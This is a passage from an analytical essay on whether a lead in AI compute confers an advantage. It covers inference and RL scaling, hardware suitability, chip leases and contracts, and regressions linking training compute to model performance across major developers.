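So RL that looks hopelessly inefficient to a developer with few users can still save money for one whose serving bill is more than twice its training bill. That tends to favour incumbents. (The slopes behind this come from one company's graphs of one test, and Khatri and colleagues' S-curve implies that the return on RL gets worse near the ceiling.)

If Ord is right that most of the gains come from inference, total computing capacity matters more. In his Forethought essay on inference, Ord points out that if each task takes 100 times as much inference, a given fleet of chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. He adds that a copied model becomes less useful to anyone without chips. Someone who steals a model or downloads an open one avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for the computing behind every answer.

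### Replies to Ord

Longer answers may reflect bigger jobs. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* makes this reply and proposes comparing the AI's cost with what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose a person charges $100 for an hour's work and an AI does the same work for $5. If a later model does a ten-hour job for $50, the cost per task has risen tenfold but is still 5% of the human cost. If the later model instead needs $50 for a one-hour job, its cost has risen from 5% to 50% of the human cost. One more doubling would make it as expensive as hiring a person, so progress of this kind can't continue for long.

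Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, with some exceptions, such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is a judgement, and the essay's graphs use invented data. A commenter proposed testing it by checking whether the cost of inference per task doubles faster than the length of the tasks that models can do.

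Some experimental evidence suggests that larger problems need longer answers. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested DeepSeek's R1-distilled models on four kinds of arithmetic and algorithmic problems of adjustable size. Answer length grew as a power of problem size. Larger models solved larger problems but didn't need systematically fewer tokens. A developer therefore can't count on a bigger model to give shorter answers, at least in this family of models.

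Redwood Research's reply matters a lot for whether AI will stay cheaper than people, but less for whether a compute lead is an advantage. A ten-hour job takes up more chips than a one-hour job, even if both are good value. A developer without enough chips for both has to turn one customer away.

Spending on inference can also improve later models. As Forethought's essay explains, a developer can let a model work on a problem for a long time, keep the good answers and train the next model on them. The next model then produces similar answers in less time. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but a developer could also generate many essays, have a model edit and grade them, and keep the best.

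DeepMind repeated a version of this process to train AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned without human games. Its network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search program called the network thousands of times to look ahead, and the combination played much better than the network alone. DeepMind had this combination play 25,000 games against itself, trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, and then started again with the improved network.

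When inference produces training data, a developer can use spare capacity to train a better model. Ord's distinction between one-off and recurring costs then starts to blur, to the advantage of whoever has the most capacity. It is still uncertain how far this extends beyond mathematics and programming.

### Whether extra inference keeps helping

A small developer can sometimes use more inference to make up for less training. Forethought's essay suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a tenfold increase in inference is worth about a fivefold (10^0.7) increase in pretraining. Suppose Small has trained its model with a tenth of Large's compute. To match Large on a task, it needs 10^(1/0.7), or about 27, times its normal inference. If its model is about a third of the size of Large's, each token takes about a third as much compute, so the task takes between eight and nine times the compute that Large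 needs. With a tenth of Large's fleet, Small could do about 1/85 as many such tasks as Large.

Small can match Large on a few tasks that matter a lot, but not across a whole business. Even on those few tasks, Small's model has to be able to use 27 times its normal inference compute, and many models can't.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes models by whether they keep improving when given more compute per task than they had during RL. The first kind stops improving, so a model trained with at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning does no better with a million than with 100,000. The second kind keeps improving far beyond the amount used in training, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation. He thinks o1 and R1 were of the first kind, and that developers began to master extrapolation only in the year before his November 2026 essay, perhaps only in some fields.

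A few unusually long training tasks could make the limit look higher than it is, so Tillman defines it by where the training compute went. Let N be the compute per task such that 99% of all training compute went to tasks using N or less. He then describes a model's extrapolation with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which extra compute stops helping. The slope, p, compares the improvement beyond N with what the earlier trend would have given:

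performance = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)],

where f is the trend up to N and C is the compute used on the task. Suppose a model scores 60% at N, and had been gaining ten points with every tenfold increase in compute. At 100N, the old trend would give 80%. If the model actually scores 70%, p is 0.5, and if it still scores 60%, p is 0.

How much a developer gains from having more chips depends heavily on p. With p = 0, Large can run ten times as many tasks as Small but can't do any of them better, provided Small has enough compute to use N on each task. To do better, Large has to train on longer tasks, which takes more RL compute. With p = 0.5, Large can put its whole fleet on one important problem, such as a security flaw or an open question in mathematics. If Small does the same, Large still has ten times as much compute for the problem and scores about five points higher.

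That return on ten times the hardware matters more than it may seem, because a research problem often has only one winner and Large doesn't have to choose between problems as strictly as Small does. Tillman expects the highest ceilings in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can detect small steps forward. He also expects extrapolation to improve as developers get better at managing long contexts and teams of agents. An estimate of p from early 2026 may therefore already be too low.

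### How to measure the returns

The amount of compute per training task is usually secret, so outsiders can't calculate N. They can still measure how a model's results change with the amount of money, tokens or time used, which is more useful than a single score.

In a hypothetical test at $1, $10 and $100 per task, model X solves 50%, 60% and 60% of the tasks, while model Y solves 45%, 57% and 69%. X leads by five points at $1, but Y leads by nine at $100. How much each model improves with more spending matters more for a compute lead. A developer that can spend $100 per task when its rival can spend only $10 gets no better results than the rival if both use X, but scores 12 points higher if both use Y.

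To compare the models with people, suppose a person would solve 40% of the tasks with a budget of $10, 65% with $100 and 90% with $1,000. X solves more tasks than the person at $10 but fewer at $100. Y still solves more at $100, but if its trend continued, it would solve about 81% at $1,000, fewer than the person. METR calls the largest budget at which an AI does at least as well as a person with the same budget its "expenditure horizon". Here it is between $10 and $100 for X, and between $100 and $1,000 for Y. As long as a model's horizon keeps rising, buyers have a reason to give it larger jobs, which use more compute.

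Measuring the score at several points during one long run may give a different curve from starting separate runs, each with its own budget, because a good model plans differently for an hour of work than for a week. It is therefore best to tell the model its budget, which should cover everything it uses, including any experiments it runs. Percentage points are also misleading near 100%, because going from 95% to 99.5% adds only 4.5 points but cuts failures tenfold.

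Comparing models at one budget may already have confused people about 2026. OpenAI's pretraining loss broke sharply from its earlier trend, but two indices of overall capability didn't. METR has hypothesized that models differ in how well they use extra output, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

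### Where the money goes

Developers' accounts track the shift more directly, although their categories are broad. OpenAI split its compute about equally between research and inference in 2025. Serving customers made up less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026.

That is compatible with Ord's 2025 claim that the major companies were starting to spend more compute serving customers than training models, because most research compute goes to work other than final training runs. More than $5.9 billion of Anthropic's bill went to things other than serving customers. If final training runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of that, as Denain and Wu estimate for OpenAI in 2024 and MiniMax, they cost at least $0.6 billion to $1.3 billion. Serving customers cost up to $3 billion, which could easily be more than twice the cost of final training. On those rough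 figures, Anthropic might be past the point where more RL is cheaper than longer answers.

The split could change quickly. Anthropic spent more on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 than it spent on compute in the whole first half. Spending labeled "research" also includes a lot of inference. In RL, the model has to generate every attempt before it can be trained on it, and generating synthetic training data is inference too. A developer could therefore report a constant research share while much of the work within it moved from pretraining to inference.

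### One fleet divided two ways

Suppose Large has 100,000 H100s for 90 days. Under the first plan it concentrates on pretraining, and under the second on RL and inference. As before, pretraining runs at 30% of peak speed and RL at 10%. The last row shows the number of answers, scaled so that the number of short answers under the first plan is 100.

| Use | Mostly pretraining | Mostly RL and inference |
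|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 70,000 chips, 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 20,000 chips, 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| RL | 10,000 chips, 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 30,000 chips, 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Serving customers | 20,000 chips, 100 short answers | 50,000 chips, 250 short answers or 8 long ones |

RL uses about 5% as much compute as pretraining under the first plan, close to R1-Zero's share, and 50% as much under the second. Long answers are assumed to be 30 times the length of short ones, as in Ord's MATH example. Large has assigned two and a half times as many chips to serving customers, but it can produce only a twelfth as many answers if they all want long ones. All of its chips are in use, and it would have good uses for more.

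Large no longer has the protection of its giant site. The first plan requires 70,000 chips in one place, with the electricity to run them, but Large can serve customers from scattered data centres. Much of RL can probably be spread out too. In the setup that Khatri and colleagues preferred, some chips produce attempts continuously while others train the model and send out new parameters. They got the best results by letting the training chips get up to eight steps ahead. They didn't test this across distant sites, but a process that tolerates slightly outdated parameters should also tolerate some delay between buildings.

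Suppose Small has one site with 10,000 chips, a tenth of Large's fleet, and rents another 30,000 scattered over ten data centres. If both developers concentrate on pretraining, Large keeps most of its tenfold lead, because the rented chips are hard to use for Small's main run. If both concentrate on RL and inference, Small can use the rented chips to serve customers and generate RL attempts, which leaves its whole site for pretraining. Large then has 20,000 chips for pretraining against Small's 10,000, and 80,000 for RL and inference against Small's 30,000, so its lead falls to between two and three times.

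But Small closed the gap by quadrupling its fleet. Renting the extra 30,000 chips for 90 days at $2 per chip-hour costs about $130 million. The shift made it easier for Small to assemble capacity from whatever was available, but it didn't reduce how much Small needed.

Large could respond by moving some of its 50,000 serving chips to RL. Moving 30,000 would double its RL compute but cut its capacity for paying customers by 60%. In the earlier example with a ceiling of 0.61, doubling RL from 2,000 to 4,000 GPU-hours raises the pass rate from 43% to 49%, but doubling it from 100,000 to 200,000 adds less than half a percentage point. The threat from a rival's serving chips therefore depends on how close its RL is to the ceiling and how much revenue it can afford to lose.

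## How to check whether existing compute can be moved to the new method

Moving 30,000 chips from serving customers to reinforcement learning can be harder in practice than in a hypothetical example. A chip may run the new method badly, be leased to another company, or arrive after the competition is over. A count of H100-equivalents includes all these chips, so each problem can make a compute lead smaller than it looks.

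### What AI chips do well

AI chips are fast at multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Each multiplication consists of many small calculations that don't depend on one another, so thousands of simple units on a chip can do them at the same time. An ordinary processor, or CPU, handles complicated sequences of instructions better but does far fewer things at once. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) reports that Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 for a network that recognised cats, and that a year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

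A chip can't use its full arithmetic speed if data reaches it too slowly. Its actual performance also depends on its memory capacity, its memory bandwidth (how fast it can read that memory), and the links that let chips exchange results when a model is too big for one of them.

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read about 3,350 gigabytes a second. Suppose it runs a model with 32 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each. The model takes up 64 gigabytes, and the chip has to read all of it to produce one token, which takes 19 milliseconds. The calculation itself needs about two operations per parameter:

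2 × 32 billion / (9.9 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 0.065 milliseconds.

With one user, the chip therefore spends over 99% of its time waiting for memory. It can serve 100 users each time it reads the model, which keeps it calculating about a third of the time. But each conversation also takes up memory, and only 16 gigabytes are left.

A method that relies on long answers may depend more on memory speed than on FLOP. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and counts as one H100-equivalent, but it reads memory about 40% faster. Two fleets with equal H100-equivalents can therefore differ by that much in how fast they run such a method.

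### The hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Her main example is neural networks. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the necessary algorithms, including backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each parameter. But CPUs were very bad at the matrix multiplications these networks need, and most specialized AI machines were built for programs that reasoned with logical rules. Deep networks became widely successful only after researchers began using GPUs built for video games.

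Researchers mostly develop ideas that run well on the chips they have, so the next successful method will probably run well on those chips too, which helps owners of large GPU fleets. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) argues that chips optimised for transformers could lead developers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a rough draft of a whole passage instead of writing one token after another.

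But the same argument weakens the evidence that compute is general-purpose. The major methods since 2012 have run well on GPUs partly because researchers dropped methods that didn't. Hooker describes one example, the capsule network, a computer vision design meant to cope better with rotated objects. It ran reasonably well on CPUs but performed very poorly on GPUs and TPUs. If a method like it turned out to be far better than the transformer, many of the chips today's leaders own would be poorly suited to it.

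Large compute holders might keep their lead even if their chips run the new method poorly. Suppose Large has 100,000 GPUs and Small has 10,000, and the new method runs at 3% of peak speed on them, where the old one ran at 30%. Large's GPUs now do the work of 10,000 and Small's do the work of 1,000, so Large still has ten times as much usable compute. Small gains on Large only if it gets better-suited chips first.

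According to Hooker, a new chip usually takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and hardware based on new materials can take 10 to 20 years. Manufacturers also want a use that will last more than three years, and no one can be sure an unproven method will last that long. A poor fit between a method and existing chips is sometimes temporary. In 2020 most chips couldn't exploit networks with many of their connections removed, but the first designs that could were already on sale. The danger for an incumbent is a method that runs badly on its own chips but well on hardware a rival can already buy.

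### GPUs, TPUs and narrower chips

GPUs are the safest chips to hold when the next method is unknown, because programmers can adapt them to many kinds of calculation and most AI software already runs on them. Google's TPUs give up some of that flexibility to do matrix multiplication efficiently. In 2024 the startup Etched announced a chip that runs only transformers, so it would be useless for a method that doesn't use them.

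Software can delay a move between chips longer than hardware does. Tom's Hardware reports that companies with their own AI chips found the software took years to mature. Google started in 2013, Amazon in 2018 and Microsoft around 2019. Amazon claims its chips bring savings of 30% to 40% on some kinds of work.

A developer that already uses several kinds of chip has done much of this work in advance. Anthropic rents Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. In Machine Heart's *How AI Companies Spending Billions*, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, describes scheduling jobs across them. OpenAI is also diversifying its chips. It has agreed to pay the chip startup Cerebras more than $20 billion over three years, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to spend more than $20 billion on Cerebras chips, receive stake* (2026), and in October it said it planned to buy TPUs.

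### Why OpenAI bought Macs

In August 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI had bought tens of thousands of Mac mini and Mac Studio computers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Purchases Tens of Thousands of Mac minis, Mac Studios* (2026) says that OpenAI uses them for reinforcement learning and training computer-use agents, which operate ordinary programs through the screen, mouse and keyboard. OpenAI already had one of the world's largest holdings of AI chips, but its new method also required other hardware.

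OpenAI's Macs are more likely the computers on which its model practises than a substitute for Nvidia's chips. 量子位's *OpenAI买几万台Mac搞强化训练！英伟达的活被苹果抢了*, a Chinese news report, presents them as a substitute, citing their cooling and the memory their CPU and GPU share. But Raschka points out that OpenAI doesn't use the Macs to train the model itself. Apple's licence allows its operating system only on Apple machines, so a model that has to learn Mac programs needs real Macs.

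If so, the Macs add to OpenAI's AI chips and don't replace any of them. At $2,000 each, 50,000 Macs would cost $100 million, or 0.2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI's president said the company would spend on compute in 2026. The Macs may be harder to get than to pay for, since the versions AI developers most want had been out of stock for months, according to the Chinese report. A shortage of equipment that makes up a small share of the compute budget can therefore delay the use of a very large fleet of chips.

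### Who can take the chips back

Owning suitable chips doesn't help if somebody else has a right to use them. In a discussion recorded on 15 July 2026, analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Google had leased out TPUs for long periods without a clause that let it take them back, which left it short of compute for its own best models (summarised in Chinese by 许, *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*). xAI, the AI division of SpaceX, had supposedly made a better deal, renting chips to Anthropic at three to four times the market price with the right to recall them in 90 days.

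Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), citing SpaceX's filing, confirms that the recall clause exists, but the clause also lets Anthropic leave the deal.

The price is harder to confirm. Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month also pays for part of a second site, Colossus 2. If we count only the 300,000 H100-equivalents in Colossus 1, the price is

$1.25 billion / (300,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $5.70 per H100-equivalent-hour.

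The true figure is lower because of the extra chips. That is less than three times the $2 that DeepSeek assumed for similar chips at the end of 2024, and prices had risen by the time of the deal. So Anthropic probably paid a premium, but an estimate of three to four times the market price looks too high.

SpaceX's freedom to recall the chips is also of limited use, because recalling Anthropic's would cost it $15 billion a year. Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, reports that rent from AI compute now makes up more than half of SpaceX's income, and that Elon Musk has sidelined some of the company's own AI projects.

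Anthropic has committed to lease more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems for five years, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Google doesn't own those systems. A separate company borrowed the money to buy them and leases them to Anthropic. Google also backs leases on the data centres that will house them, and at one site it can take over the lease, but only if the tenant stops paying. *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) describes such guarantees as Google's way of selling TPUs. Because Google has sold the chips, it is plausible that no clause lets it recall them, but the full contracts aren't public.

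Google seems to be short of compute that it can move. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, according to Epoch AI, and it rents more from SpaceX for $920 million a month. Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, adds that Google can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027. Musk says Google wants more, but he has a commercial interest in saying so. At Anthropic's price, $920 million a month would rent about 220,000 H100-equivalents, around 4% of what Google owned at the end of 2025. A company with that many chips would rent a few more only if it couldn't easily free its own. The contracts don't show whether the leases also explain the weakness SemiAnalysis saw in Google's models.

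Customer demand can tie up chips even when no lease does. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying users were running into usage limits and outages in spring 2026. Moving chips to a new method would have worsened these problems. But demand varies over the day. *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026) describes how Anthropic counted use between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time more heavily towards subscribers' limits, because it had spare capacity at other hours. A method that can stop and start, as much of reinforcement learning can, could use the spare capacity without taking any from customers.

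### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's stock-market filing of November 2026 shows how a developer can be short of both flexibility and capacity. It lists $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, with some payments running to 2045. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion of this is conditional or can be terminated. The other $681.6 billion, about three-quarters, is presumably much harder to escape. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments.

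These promises secure capacity that rivals can't have, but they are also a bet on particular chips. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) puts the share tied to TPUs at roughly $400 billion. Anthropic will have bought a lead years in advance if the next method suits TPUs, but otherwise it will still have to pay for them and find the money for other chips.

Flexible capacity avoids that risk but costs more. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute, which it says costs significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) gives two main reasons why a $974 million operating profit became a $567 million loss: this spending and a $2 billion charge for matching donations. The short-term contracts were equal to about half of the quarter's compute and infrastructure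 costs, which were 58% of revenue.

### How long new capacity takes

If the existing chips don't suit the new method, or aren't available, the developer has to get others. Epoch AI estimates that the wait grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in the size of the project, because larger projects run into obstacles that take longer to overcome.

| What the developer has to do | Investment | Typical wait |
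|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Expand a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Construction times vary a lot between projects. xAI built the first part of Colossus in 122 days, while Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site to take four to five years. Nesov's estimate of one to two years for a $45 billion campus is shorter than the table's.

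The estimates date from 2025, and the row for renting already looks out of date. SpaceX was to hand over capacity worth $15 billion a year to Anthropic within two months of their agreement. Renting can be that fast at a huge scale, but only if somebody has a finished data centre they don't need.

Epoch AI also expected investors to release money in steps and wait for results between them. Its later study of Anthropic found that lenders were less cautious, committing nearly $50 billion to a programme that Anthropic had announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Even so, the TPU systems arrive in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, so money can shorten the wait for a decision more easily than the wait for hardware.

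An incumbent with the wrong chips can still install new ones in its existing buildings, and this need not take long. By late 2025, the cloud company CoreWeave had cut the time from delivery to paid use from about three months to a few weeks. Power may be scarcer than chips. According to a Stanford course page, chip production is growing 45% a year and energy capacity only 15%.

### How fast chips lose value

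A developer with unsuitable chips could also sell them or rent them out to pay for better ones. How much this helps depends on how much money the old chips bring in. In theory, they lose value quickly. Epoch AI's estimates of how fast new chips improve in performance per dollar range from about 30% to 49% a year. If buyers cared only about performance per dollar, a three-year-old chip would be worth between 30% and 46% of its original price.

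In 2026 scarcity affected chip rents more than age did. In late November an H200 rented for $6.53 an hour, over three times what DeepSeek had assumed two years earlier for a chip of the same generation. *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026) reports that H200 rents had by then dropped 16% since early November, and rents for Nvidia's newer B300 had dropped 24% since mid-October. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to others at about $5 an hour.

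Parekh quotes a JPMorgan forecast that manufacturers will ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025. A developer that stops buying chips will quickly lose share of the world's compute, even if all the chips it has still work.

Current rental prices for chips are a poor guide to what the chips would be worth after a change of method. Those prices reflect demand for today's methods, and if a new method made a type of chip obsolete, its owners would all try to get rid of it at the same time.

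### What share could run the new method within six months?

Six months is a useful limit because rivals took about four months to release strong reasoning models after o1, and because even buying chips takes about six. Within that time, a developer mostly has to use compute it already owns or can rent.

To estimate the share, divide the holding into blocks of similar chips under similar contracts. For each block, multiply its capacity by how well the chips run the new method, compared with the best-suited ones, and by the part the developer could free in time. Here is an invented example for Large, which has a million H100-equivalents:

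| Block | Capacity | Fit | Part free within 6 months | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New GPUs used for research | 300,000 | 1.0 | 90% | 270,000 |
| New GPUs serving customers | 300,000 | 1.0 | 30% | 90,000 |
| Chips leased out for five years | 200,000 | 1.0 | 0% | 0 |
| Older GPUs with too little memory | 150,000 | 0.4 | 100% | 60,000 |
| Chips that arrive in nine months | 50,000 | 1.0 | 0% | 0 |
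| Total | 1,000,000 | | | 420,000 |

Large could use 42% of its holding for the new method. Small has 100,000 new GPUs, with 70,000 in research and 30,000 serving customers. If Small can free the same share of each group as Large can, it will have 72,000 GPUs for the new method, and Large's lead will be a little under sixfold instead of tenfold.

Most of the inputs are easier to find for some developers than for others. Filings and news reports often give the length of leases and notice periods, and anyone who has the method can test its fit on one chip of each kind. Estimating how much of its serving fleet a developer would give up requires a guess about its priorities, and the result depends heavily on that guess. If Large freed 60% of its serving chips, it would have 510,000 chips available and lead sevenfold.

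Rented capacity can change the answer just as much. If Small rented 50,000 H200s at $5 an hour each, it would pay about $1.1 billion for six months and have 122,000 usable chips in total, which would cut Large's lead to about 3.4-fold. Large could prevent this by renting the chips first.

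## How to compare developers' compute with their results

A sixfold lead in usable compute is worth having only if leads of that size usually produce better models. One way to check this is to fit a statistical model to hundreds of released systems and see how closely their scores follow compute. Another is to look at developers whose models ranked much higher or lower than you would expect from their compute.

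### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, examined 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic multiple-choice questions, and its training compute. Scores bunch up near 0% and 100%, so they converted each score y, as a fraction, to log-odds and fitted

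ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀(C) + time + developer + model.

C is the training compute. The time term captures better methods that became available to all developers. The developer term captures whatever lets one company consistently score higher with the same compute (its "secret sauce"). The model term covers the remaining variation, such as the effect of an unusually good or bad training run.

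β came out at 0.79, so a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute. Dividing any other term by β converts it into compute. The time term rose by 0.69 over the period, which is worth a factor of

10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5.

By the end, developers needed 7.5 times less compute to reach a given score. Differences between developers could be much larger, up to 61-fold among smaller models. Microsoft used its compute about 60 times as efficiently as the typical small developer, while DeepSeek was only 2.3 times as efficient.

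Training compute accounted for most of the best models' performance. The top model in the first year of the data, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%. The top model at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85% and used about 5,000 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's to training compute, which they summarise as 80 to 90%.

Rivals competing at the same time differ far less in compute than Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, which came out in different years and differ 5,000-fold. The model term therefore matters much more in a contest between rivals, and the 80 to 90% figure should not be read as the share of contests that compute decides. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as a model at the 10th.

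We can turn that spread into a rough chance of an upset. If the model terms follow a bell curve, a 41-fold gap between those percentiles means a standard deviation of 0.63 in powers of ten, and the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 0.89. Of two models from equally efficient developers, the one with ten times the compute would then be worse about 13% of the time. With only three times the compute, it would be worse about 30% of the time. (Leading developers probably have fewer bad results than this at the top, because they can test several versions and release the best.)

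The regression also gives a weak check on whether better methods favor large developers. When Mertens and colleagues let β change over time, it rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last. In the earlier formula for scale-dependent gains, this gives a = 1 − 0.64/0.80 = 0.2, which would turn a tenfold lead into an 18-fold one. But the standard error of the change was larger than the change, so the data are also consistent with gains that don't depend on scale.

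### Two limits of the regression

The data end in March 2025, before most of the growth in reinforcement learning. Mertens and colleagues also left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no figures for the compute these models use while answering. With those models included, training compute explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it was still the largest factor. The result therefore describes the pretraining era fairly well, but we can't assume it holds in 2026.

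The other limit, which matters more for judging a compute lead, is that C includes only the compute used to train one model, not the developer's total. Most research compute goes to experiments, which C leaves out. If those experiments lead to a better recipe, the regression attributes it to the developer's secret sauce, even though compute helped produce it. C also leaves out the compute used for any stronger model whose outputs the developer trained on, which could explain some of the very efficient small models.

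For both reasons, the regression may understate how much large holdings contribute. But we can't predict from it whether a company with large holdings will use them to train a leading model, and several such companies have not done so.

(The compute figures for large closed models are outside estimates. Without them, the best late model in the data is DeepSeek-V3, and compute remains the largest contributor to the improvement. The 809 models are also less independent than they sound, since hundreds of them are variants of the same 211 base models.)

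### Google, Meta, xAI and Amazon

Google is the best-known mismatch between compute and results. Its researchers had invented the transformer and it was already making its own AI chips when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2023, Google's leaders saw products like ChatGPT as an existential threat to its search business, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

The size of the mismatch between compute and results depends on which chips we count. At the end of 2024, Google owned about 1.36 million H100-equivalents, three and a half times what OpenAI used. But Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had only about 420,000 of them (with a range of 214,000 to 775,000), compared with 384,000 for OpenAI, so most of Google's apparent advantage was in chips that DeepMind didn't use.

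Google had caught up by August 2025, when Stratechery's *Paradigm Shifts and the Winner's Curse* described Gemini as competitive with the best models and praised its combination with Google's own chips. But in July 2026 SemiAnalysis's analysts ranked Google fifth, according to 许, although DeepMind had probably been second in compute seven months earlier. They blamed the long leases that tied up Google's chips, and said the resulting shortage had driven away leading researchers. That ranking is one firm's judgement, and Google has since released Gemini 4, which is among the strongest public models.

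Meta had less excuse for a weak model. In 2024 it trained Llama 3 405B on 16,000 H100s, using about twice as much compute as GPT-4 took, and then built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train Llama 4. That model, released in April 2025, was a disappointment. Meta responded by spending $15 billion to bring in the head of the data company Scale AI and promising its new AI lab more compute per researcher than any rival had. By the end of 2025 the lab had about a million H100-equivalents, though Epoch AI's range is 606,000 to 1.64 million.

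A year after the hiring spree, Meta still hadn't caught the leaders. The SemiAnalysis discussion treats OpenAI and Anthropic as the front-runners, and describes Meta's plan to sell computing capacity as a way to recover its investment if its own models don't need the capacity. Meta had a million H100-equivalents for its own AI lab, but it was also one of Anthropic's larger customers. One analyst estimated that it supplied 3% to 5% of Anthropic's annualised revenue.

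xAI had less compute in total, about 615,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but it concentrated a lot of it on single models. Epoch AI judges that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, and gives them as examples of why the best American models aren't always the ones with the most training compute. By renting Colossus 1 to Anthropic, xAI gave up a site about half as large as everything it had used at the end of 2025. It hasn't left the race, since it also planned to expand its second site to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

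Amazon is a different case because for years it hardly tried to lead. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon and four other American technology companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Amazon had roughly 2.5 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI used, but it rents much of that to customers. One site in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000. The amount that Amazon's own model developers get isn't public.

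Stratechery argued in August 2025 that Amazon was treating AI models as a commodity that customers would choose on price, as they choose storage. The essay compares Amazon with Microsoft and Nokia, which assumed that dominating personal computers and older phones would help them win in smartphones. Both used their enormous resources to defend what had worked before.

On 1 December 2026 Amazon (2026) released Ergo, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run), along with an unusually detailed table of results. These are the scores on coding tests for Ergo, the Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and two leading closed models:

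| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.2 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 65.2 |
| ProgramBench (public) | 23.5 | 24.1 | 54.8 | 63.5 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (public) | 31.5 | 29.3 | 65.5 | 69.9 |
| AI SWE (Amazon's own) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 80.8 | 78.7 |
| Ultra Long Horizon (Amazon's own) | 20.5 | 13.1 | 44.9 | 72.6 |

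Ergo trailed Kimi on three of the four public tests, clearly on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench and barely on ProgramBench. It did better on Amazon's own tests, which draw on work from Amazon's businesses and which Amazon says it kept out of training. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that Ergo ranks fourth among open models and 32nd overall on a separate index of agent tasks.

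Ergo was also 50% faster than Kimi and about 10% cheaper per task on AI SWE, so Amazon may have got roughly what it wanted. Its case is weak evidence of what a company could do if it put most of 2.5 million H100-equivalents into one model, but it does show that a company may use its chips for other things.

### DeepSeek and Moonshot

These Chinese developers, by contrast, have strong results relative to their compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train R1, and speculatively guesses that OpenAI used 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. If both figures are right, DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics with a tenth of the training compute. For the o1 figure, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and added relatively little compute, so the true ratio could be quite different.

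Open models did not keep catching up after DeepSeek's success. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release in January 2025. R1 appeared before the leaders had put much compute into reinforcement learning, and that may have been an unusually good time for a developer with few chips.

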